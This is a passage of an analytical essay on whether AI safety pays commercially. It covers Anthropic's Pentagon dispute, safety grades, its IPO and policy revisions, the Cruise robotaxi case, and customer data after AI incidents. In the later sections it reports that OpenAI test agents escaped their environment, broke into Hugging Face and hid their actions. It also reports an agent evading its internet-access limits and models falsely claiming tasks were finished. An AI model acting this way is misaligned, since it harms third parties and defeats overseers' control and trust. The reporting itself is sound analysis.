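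Anthropic and the Pentagon both appealed to reliability. Dario Amodei argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, thought the department had reason to fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A customer that wants the model to obey sees a refusal as a defect, even if Anthropic regards it as a safeguard. The department also had little reason to pay for the limit on surveillance, which mainly protects people outside the contract.

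Even if the department had paid Anthropic the contract's full $200 million in a single year, that would have been about 4% of the company's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. The designation put much more revenue at risk, because other companies that worked for the department might also have had to give up Claude. Anthropic warned that it could lose billions, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*.

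Few customers can blacklist a supplier, so we can infer little from the case about how an ordinary company would behave. Even the Pentagon found Claude hard to give up. In March, it was still using the model to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Customers may accept a developer's limits on an unusually capable product that they would reject on a weaker one.

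### Distrust and rising use

Americans have become more uneasy about AI while using it more. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Pew also found that the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in the summer of 2023 to 34% in early 2025.

People who say they distrust AI may use it anyway because they don't act on what they tell pollsters, like the travellers who said they would avoid the Boeing 737 MAX. It can also be sensible to distrust AI and still use it. Someone worried about a catastrophe would lose a useful tool by giving up a chatbot, without making the catastrophe noticeably less likely. The same person can support a rule that would bind every developer. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and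 data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Many people do seem to want third-party safety, but they ask the government for it rather than the companies whose products they use.

### Which kinds of safety buyers reward

Businesses reward safety when it protects them from losses they would notice and bear themselves, such as wrong answers, leaked data and interrupted service. Consumers reward it less reliably, because a harmful answer can be pleasant to read. Both may resist a safeguard that inconveniences them, even if it protects other people.

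Developers have a reason to respond to these preferences. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, to interrupt harmless work less often, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs*. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic found it less likely than earlier models to ignore constraints, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task, but more likely to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. These results are what one would expect if buyers paid for dependable work and cared less about misuse, though they don't prove that customer demand shaped the model.

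Buyers also have trouble telling whether a model is as safe as they want. Anthropic warned investors that it might discover some of a model's capabilities only after release and then have to withdraw or modify it, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A customer running a short trial is unlikely to find what the developer missed. Customers can learn a fair amount about everyday reliability by trying a model on their own work, but they won't learn how it responds to a determined attacker.

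## Whether safety-focused AI companies fall behind

Customers can't easily judge how a model would respond to a determined attacker, but outside experts have graded AI developers on safety. If caution is a serious handicap, the developers with the best grades should have weaker models and slower sales than their rivals.

### Grades for safety

The best-known grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's campaign group, updates about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Each expert gives letter grades in the areas they know. The institute converts these to numbers (an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0), averages them within each area, and then averages the areas.

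| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The last column covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. No company scored higher than a D+, so even the most safety-focused company on the list is careful only compared with the others.

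The experts rely mostly on what companies publish, and the institute admits that it can't verify company claims or always distinguish secrecy from bad practice. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. xAI answered for earlier editions but not this one, so its fall from a D to an F may partly reflect missing information. Two of the 37 indicators are answering the survey and supporting an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. A company could run its laboratory carefully and still lose marks on both.

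Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so it can't stop users from removing the models' safeguards. This is a real danger as well as a disadvantage in the scoring.

### Grades for capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a comparable measure of how capable models are, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines the results of dozens of benchmarks. A simple average would be unfair, because developers test their models on different benchmarks and some are much harder than others. Epoch therefore estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

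1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability is 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%. Epoch chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 167.

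A single benchmark score is an incomplete measure of whether a company has fallen behind. Most of the benchmarks test mathematics, coding and knowledge, and a model can do well on them and still be expensive, unreliable or unpleasant to work with. Developers may also train their models with well-known benchmarks in mind. Outsiders can't test a model that its developer is holding back, so a cautious company may look less capable than it is.

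The three companies with the best safety grades are also the three that usually compete for the top of Epoch's index. This suggests that safety work hasn't made them fall behind, but the evidence is weak because the Future of Life Institute mostly grades companies that have, or recently had, one of the most capable models. A developer so careful that it could no longer compete would never have received a grade. Being ahead may also improve a company's safety grade, since leading companies can afford large safety teams and have more dangerous models to test.

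Safety work doesn't seem necessary for building a good model either. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, says only three models have ever made the competition feel small and dumb to him, including Anthropic's Fable and xAI's Grok 4.

### Low grades and plenty of money

The companies at the bottom of the table have still attracted investors. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised about $86 billion in a public share sale in June 2026, at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Much of that value lies in rockets and satellites, so the sale shows only that xAI's poor safety record didn't deter investors from buying shares in its owner. Investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025, and Z.ai raised more than $500 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. If safety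 were already a commercial necessity, these companies should have had more trouble raising money.

Safe Superintelligence is at the other extreme. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. It said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure could not distort its work. In April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product and only a few dozen employees.

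Safe Superintelligence shows that investors don't always punish a developer for refusing to race to market. But its investors were probably betting on Sutskever's scientific reputation, which few other founders could match. Its example also provides no evidence about how customers respond, because it has no customers, and neither index covers the company, because it has released no model.

### What Anthropic gave up by waiting

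Anthropic is a better test because it has customers as well as the highest safety grade. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it didn't want to speed up the development of more capable AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released the first Claude early in 2023, but only to users it had approved, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Claude 2, released in July, was the first version open to the general public.

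ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot, and by October 2025 it had 800 million weekly users. Anthropic may therefore have missed out on much of the consumer market by waiting to release Claude. We can't be sure, because an earlier Claude from an unknown company might not have caught on.

The delay didn't keep Anthropic out of the business market. Its run rate, which is recent monthly revenue scaled to a full year, rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $9 billion at the end. Because the company was growing so fast, its actual revenue for 2025 was about half that final figure. Actual revenue also grew quickly, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) gives almost $17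 billion for the third quarter alone.

At that quarterly rate, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in October, according to an unnamed source in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The two companies may calculate these figures differently, but Anthropic has clearly not fallen behind. Investors had already valued it above OpenAI in May, at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). It also made a small operating profit in the second quarter while OpenAI's losses grew, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

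There was another delay that same quarter. Anthropic gave Mythos to a few trusted organisations in April but sold nothing comparable to the public until it released Fable in June. Its revenue still more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. A company can apparently hold back its best model for two months without much commercial harm if customers are happy with the models it does sell. We can infer little from this about a company whose rivals already sell something better, or about a delay of a year.

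### Counting business customers

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and expense software, uses payment records to estimate what share of its business customers pay for AI products, and which developers they pay. The resulting index doesn't depend on AI companies' own claims. In April 2026, 34.4% of these customers paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, which put Anthropic ahead for the first time.

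The index counts a firm with one cheap subscription the same as one that spends millions, and it counts a firm that pays both developers once for each. It excludes free use and can miss companies that buy Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Young technology firms also make up a larger share of Ramp's customers than of American businesses as a whole, which probably helps a developer known for its coding tools. A lead of two percentage points in such a sample doesn't prove that Anthropic leads among all businesses.

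In a survey by the technology publication VentureBeat, however, Anthropic trailed OpenAI among the platforms businesses used to build and run AI agents. Both results can be right, because a company may pay Anthropic for a coding assistant while running its customer service agents on a platform from OpenAI or Microsoft. Some platforms also let customers choose Claude as the underlying model. Large companies tend to favour agent platforms from suppliers whose software they already use. Neither source covered whether safety affected the choice.

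### Why Anthropic grew

Anthropic's success is compatible with the claim that safety sells, but there are at least three other explanations.

Coding is the most obvious source of Anthropic's growth. The Paypers and Israel National News both name Claude Code, its tool for writing and editing software, as a main driver. Programmers can quickly check whether code works, and a company that pays its programmers well can easily justify the cost of a tool that speeds them up. Two customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and observers believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft, according to The New Republic. Both develop AI models themselves, so they are not typical of cautious businesses looking for a supplier they can trust.

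Timing probably helped too. Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025, when models had just become good enough to work on software for long stretches without help. If a company with the same safety record had released its tool a year later, it might have found that customers had already chosen a competitor.

Anthropic can sell only as much Claude as its computers can run. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by 2029. Anthropic, which has the best safety grade of any developer, is thus renting computers from SpaceX's AI business, which has an F. Having enough computers lets Anthropic meet demand for Claude, but it doesn't explain that demand.

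Anthropic's growth offers a rough test of whether customers choose mainly on safety or on performance. Israel National News' figures imply that the company's revenue rose by about 140% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by 47% from the second to the third. Its reputation for safety can't have changed nearly that much, and it came first in the July index. The competition did change. thezvi expects growth to pick up again after the September release of Opus 5.5, which he considers the best model available. This pattern fits customers who choose mainly on performance.

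The test is inconclusive because the slowdown may also be due to a safeguard, Anthropic's rule on storing customers' data. The rule's replacement could provide a better test. If customers who had avoided Fable began to buy it while the model and price stayed the same, we could estimate the sales lost because of the old rule.

Safety could also have contributed to Anthropic's sales indirectly. The company's mission could have attracted unusually good researchers, who then built an unusually good coding tool. If so, rivals would have to match Anthropic's appeal to researchers, which might require a sincere commitment to safety, but the demand for that commitment would come from researchers rather than customers.

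### Two readings of Anthropic's success

Supporters, like Anthropic's executives, attribute the company's success to its focus on safety. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei adds that businesses pay for models they can understand and control, and that these qualities are also necessary to avoid disaster.

Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, thinks safety helps Anthropic in a different way. He has some sympathy for cynics who call its warnings marketing, and he asks why a company that considered Mythos too dangerous for the public released a version of it two months later. He argues that developers spend billions on a model, then competitors, mostly Chinese, copy much of what it can do and give the result away, so a developer that wants to survive can't withhold its best work. In Thompson's view, Anthropic behaves much as its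 commercial interests require, but is unusual in sincerely believing that it is the right company to lead. He thinks this belief gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively and even to defy the government.

If Amodei is right, Anthropic's rivals will have to copy its safeguards, but if Thompson is right, they need to copy its products and drive and could leave the safeguards out. Thompson's account fits the release of Fable better than a simple story about caution does, but it is hard to test because almost any profitable decision by a sincere company would fit it.

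### What Anthropic told its investors

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list on a stock exchange. American law requires a company to disclose its risks to investors before selling them shares, so its prospectus is a more careful statement than an interview. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft in which Anthropic stated its belief that "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

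The draft said that safety work takes many resources and competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. It also said that new models drive usage and revenue, and that staying at the frontier involves releasing models in a continuous, overlapping series. Anthropic did not disclose its total spending on safety, but it had earlier said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. That is close to the 5% that Gan took as the starting point for laboratories that are racing. Anthropic's success therefore doesn't show how a company would fare if it spent a quarter of its research computing on safety.

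The public version of Anthropic's IPO filing, submitted in October, devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The length means little, since companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But two of the warnings bear on the commercial argument. One is that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports, whereas a race to the top should lead them to do so. The other is that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Like the nuclear utilities, Anthropic could suffer for other companies' mistakes, but it has no equivalent of INPO to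 make those companies more careful.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also describes how the company is supposed to resist pressure from shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance their financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. On other matters, the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, however many shares the public buys. Investors therefore can't fire Dario Amodei for being too careful, which is what Russell thought would happen to any chief executive who slowed down alone.

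This protects caution only as long as the founders and trustees want to be cautious. thezvi, who read the prospectus, thinks the trust looks good for governance but not for safety, and notes that the founders can overrule it with their employees' support. He also finds that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company's central business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

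Anthropic's safety mission and tight founder control evidently didn't deter investors, at least when its revenue was growing this fast. The company sold its shares for $83 each, more than it had planned to ask, and raised over $81 billion. The price rose 17% on the first day. Prospective buyers had lowered their estimates of the company's value in the weeks before the sale, but according to The Paypers they did so after a briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares. Nobody knows whether investors would have paid less for the same company without the mission.

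### How quickly rivals copied safety frameworks

A race to the top requires rivals to follow the leader, and the best-documented case of this is safety frameworks. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards the company would need before developing more capable models. Other companies then published their own frameworks.

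| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | August 2025 | 23 |

The first two followed quickly, and Anthropic's example probably influenced them. Governments had more influence on the later ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris meeting, and xAI released a draft at about the same time. Mistral and Z.ai had made the same promise, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework. The institute also links the latest updates by the five American developers to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. There is little sign that customers asked for the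 frameworks or the updates.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, sees Meta's delay as an example of what he calls the adoption problem, the difficulty of getting every relevant developer to adopt good enough practices. He wants laws to set a minimum standard and competition to improve on it. He adds that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed that a race to the top would be enough.

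A published framework can also lack substance, so counting frameworks would overstate the success of the race to the top. The institute's experts found that the frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. In xAI's case, they found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

### What Anthropic removed from its policy

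The strongest commitment in Anthropic's original policy was to stop training more capable models if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and to wait until the safeguards were adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now considers delaying development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work.

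Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Gan's model partly supports this, since one laboratory slowing down brings only part of the benefit. The argument is reasonable, but sceptics make it too. In 2023 Anthropic presented its policy as a standard that competition would spread, and less than three years later it cited competition as a reason to weaken the policy.

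OpenAI made its safeguards depend on competitors' actions before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it revised its framework so that it could relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Companies can evidently copy one another's exceptions as well as their safeguards, although the order of events doesn't prove that any of them did.

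Russell, one of the seven experts, commented in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than the policies, which still require tests and safeguards. Anthropic kept first place in the index after the revision, although the institute urged it to restore the promise.

The leading companies have since expressed support for a pause on different terms. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. Each wants other leading developers, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time in a way that everyone can verify. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, ten days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The only step he committed the company to taking on its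 own was admitting outside evaluators.

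## What AI accidents have cost the companies responsible

Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace followed a summer in which AI agents from several leading developers, including Anthropic, caused trouble outside their test environments. These incidents are an early test of whether accidents hurt an AI company commercially. Self-driving cars are an older and simpler test, because their accidents happen on public streets and a company without a permit can't carry passengers.

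### The collision that took Cruise off the road

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, a San Francisco company developing self-driving cars, in 2016. By 2022, Cruise was charging passengers for rides in driverless cars. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and its main rival, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her too. Cruise later explained that the car's software mistook this for a side collision. The car therefore tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

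News reports had blamed Cruise for the whole accident, and its managers were determined to correct them. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. In meetings that day with state and federal regulators and the mayor's office, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they never mentioned it aloud. Internet problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. Police, fire and transport officials saw it without interruptions that afternoon, noticed the dragging and asked about it.

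On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It judged the cars unsafe for public roads and said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service nationwide, and later stopped its other driving.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, interviewed 88 employees and contractors, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. GM accepted the criticism of Cruise's leaders, hoping this would help get its cars back on the road, according to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). The lawyers did not interview any regulators, so their report gives only Cruise's side of its meetings with them.

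Cruise's chief executive resigned, nine managers and other staff left in December, and the company laid off 24% of its workforce, according to CBT News. The fines were small by comparison, totaling about $2.1 million. Cruise paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to California over allegations of a cover-up. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had offered $75,000 to settle the cover-up allegations, which could have led to a fine of $1.5 million.

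GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. The fines came to about 0.02% of that. Losing the permit cost far more, because Cruise sold no driverless rides for more than a year while it still paid its engineers and a rival in the same city kept growing.

It's less clear that the accident caused GM's exit. GM attributed its decision to the time and money Cruise would need to expand and to growing competition among robotaxi companies. The accident made both problems worse, but Cruise was already losing billions of dollars a year. Ford and Volkswagen closed their own self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without a comparable accident. But Uber's history resembles Cruise's. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the state suspended its testing, and Uber sold the self-driving business in 2020. An accident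 probably makes it easier for a company to close a project it was already struggling to justify.

### Why Waymo kept growing

Waymo ran a similar service in the same city as Cruise, with similar permits. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and investors valued it at $126 billion. Cruise's accident didn't destroy the public's willingness to ride in driverless cars, and it removed Waymo's closest competitor. One company's accident evidently hurt the reputation of others much less here than in nuclear power.

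Waymo also publishes much more evidence about safety than any frontier developer does. Its researchers compare its crash rate per mile with an estimate for human drivers on the same kinds of roads:

reduction in crashes = 1 − Waymo's crash rate / human crash rate

A study of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars up to January 2025 found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, than estimated for human drivers. Waymo employees did the research, and the estimates for human drivers are uncertain because people don't report every crash. But the differences are large, and outsiders can check many of the crashes because American companies must report them to the federal regulator.

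Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to tell us much about deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.3 fatalities per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one over that distance if Waymo's cars were as safe as the average human driver. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before October 2023 without injuring a pedestrian, but nobody could have learned from a good record on common accidents how its software would behave with a person trapped under the car.

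Waymo has continued to expand despite its own incidents. In December 2025, it recalled more than 3,000 cars to update their software after some had driven past stopped school buses. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Waymo said it had contacted them on the day of the collision.

In October 2025, a Waymo car also killed a cat that was well known in San Francisco's Mission district. The death caused an outcry and led a local politician to demand more control over robotaxis, but passengers kept riding in them. Russell had predicted that the whole domestic robot industry would go out of business if one robot cooked its owner's cat. His example was a poor guide to the Waymo case, perhaps because the cat didn't belong to the passengers.

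### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's computer systems in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of two models. About 700 agents took part, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). They had left the test environment, and they tried to hide what they had done. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face.

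Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and it disclosed another case in September. Google and Meta have also had test incidents. These cases differ in seriousness, but a customer who wanted to punish OpenAI by switching to another leading developer would not have found one with a clean record.

The attack matters for reliability as well as third-party safety. Hugging Face was a third party, but businesses that let an agent work on their own computers also need it to stay within its permissions, so customers had a selfish reason to take notice. But they could also have reasoned that a security test with special settings was a poor guide to the products they were buying.

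### Pauses, inquiries and a lawsuit

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week later. On 20 September, an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

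Delays like these could easily cost more than any fine. If a new model would bring in $5 billion a year, a two-week delay would cost about $190 million in sales and a three-month delay $1.25 billion, or more if customers chose a rival's model in the meantime. OpenAI has not published such an estimate, and some of the revenue might be delayed rather than lost.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to the claim that safety and commercial interest coincide, because a model that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous to outsiders and hard to sell. But OpenAI had already had an embarrassing accident by then, and politicians were watching it closely. We can't tell whether the company would have been as careful in June.

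Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack in September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. According to Axios, the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it should not be counted entirely as a consequence.

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, did not sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. Paying the full amount would barely have affected OpenAI's finances, since its operating loss in its most recent quarter was about $13.5 billion, or roughly $100 million every 16 hours.

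A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September. It wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission and requiring the company to change how it develops AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies partly on a new California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

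LASST, which was not a victim of the attack, argues that the attack harmed it because its staff had to spend time explaining the dangers to regulators and the public. A court may decide that this kind of harm doesn't entitle LASST to sue, and could then end the case without ruling on whether OpenAI was responsible for its agents. If LASST wins, the court order could restrict OpenAI's work much more than a payment to Hugging Face would.

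### Did business customers leave?

Ramp's payment records provide the best available evidence on business customers. In June, the last month before the attack, 39.5% of Ramp's American customers paid OpenAI, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). The later figures come from the lab's monthly updates, including *Cracks in the AI thesis* for July and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* for September. The August figures are calculated from the changes that Ramp reported in September.

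| 2026 | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | 39.5% | 43.6% |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Ramp's April figures were several points lower for both companies, probably because Ramp has since changed how it counts, so they shouldn't be compared with these.

There is no sign that OpenAI lost many customers. Its share in Ramp's sample fell by about 0.2 percentage points in August and then recovered. Losing a tenth of its customers would have cut that share by about 4 points. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, puts the sample at more than 70,000 organisations. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Ramp's sample isn't random, but its biases should be much the same from month to month, so a loss of even one customer in forty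 would probably have been visible.

OpenAI might still have grown faster without the attack. One way to check is to compare it with Anthropic. From June to October, OpenAI's share rose by 1.1 points and Anthropic's by 2.4, so Anthropic gained 1.3 points more in four months. In June alone, before the attack, Anthropic had gained 1.5 points more. By this measure, OpenAI did better relative to Anthropic after the attack.

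Counting customers can hide a large loss of revenue. Ramp finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what its customers spend on the two companies. Suppose ten of every thousand OpenAI customers provide 80% of its revenue in equal parts, and two of those ten leave. OpenAI's revenue would fall by 16%, but the share of businesses paying it would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The spending figures don't show such a loss either. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that businesses' spending on OpenAI's models through usage charges grew by 2.1% in October, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's. *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that spending on Anthropic's models had fallen by 13% a month earlier. Anthropic's fall shows that a single month's figures can mislead, because a similar fall at OpenAI would have looked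 like customers reacting to the attack.

The share of Ramp's customers that paid for any AI product still rose in August, September and October, reaching 56.8%. xAI, which Ramp calls SpaceXAI, grew fastest in October. Its share rose by 2.2 points to 6.3%, three months after the Future of Life Institute had given it an F for safety. Kharazian links this growth to its coding tool and a popular agent. xAI started from a low base, but businesses evidently tried its products despite the grade.

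### OpenAI's revenue and its search for investors

OpenAI says its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, which included the attack and the weeks of bad publicity that followed. It also says its annualised revenue from businesses doubled and that it has 1.2 billion weekly users. The company gave these figures to the Financial Times while it was trying to raise money, so they are not independent.

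OpenAI's revenue is uncertain. An unnamed source put it at about $50 billion a year in October, while unnamed sources had told Axios in late September that it was close to $70 billion. If the lower estimate and OpenAI's growth claim are both accurate, its annualised revenue was about $29 billion at the end of June. Either estimate implies that revenue grew rapidly after the attack, although it might have grown faster without it.

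Investors have resisted OpenAI's latest attempt to raise money. The company was valued at $852 billion in March. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by December it was seeking only $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and was still struggling to complete the deal. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) takes this account from the Financial Times, which relied on six unnamed people. OpenAI has also postponed its stock market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

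The attack probably did not cause the $150 billion fall in OpenAI's target valuation, because OpenAI set the higher target two months after the attack, when investors already knew about it. The later training pause and the shelved model may have contributed, since both delay revenue, but investors had plenty of other reasons to hesitate.

Investors could now buy shares in Anthropic, whose operating loss in the latest quarter was $567 million. OpenAI's was about 24 times as large. Worries about whether spending on AI would pay off had also pushed down the shares of Google, Meta and Nvidia. They affected Anthropic too, which listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than the $2 trillion initially expected. OpenAI's target fell by about 11%.

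### Other events in the same months

OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so economists can't run an event study of the attack. Monthly customer figures are a poor substitute, particularly in a market that changes so much within a month.

Both companies released important new models between June and October. Kitson reports that Kharazian credited OpenAI's recovery in August to products that appealed to developers, and thought Anthropic's Fable suffered from its price and strict rules on storing data. In July, Fable cost roughly twice as much per unit of text as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and made up only 6% of the text that businesses bought from Anthropic. If OpenAI lost customers because of the attack, it may have gained others because of Fable's price, and the Ramp figures would show only the net change.

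Anthropic is also a bad control group for measuring the effect of OpenAI's accident, because it disclosed break-ins of its own in the same month. Both companies might have lost customers for the same reason, and comparing them would not reveal that shared loss. Overall AI use continued to rise, which is some evidence against a large shared loss, but we don't know how fast it would have risen without the accidents.

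Accidents may also affect decisions that take longer than four months. A bank choosing an agent supplier for the next five years may care about the attack even if it keeps its existing chatbot subscriptions. But long contracts don't seem to explain why customers stayed. Firms have told Ramp that their contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic are not particularly restrictive, and many firms pay both developers.

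Anthropic's listing will make an event study possible if one of its own models causes a serious accident.

### Why Cruise closed and OpenAI did not

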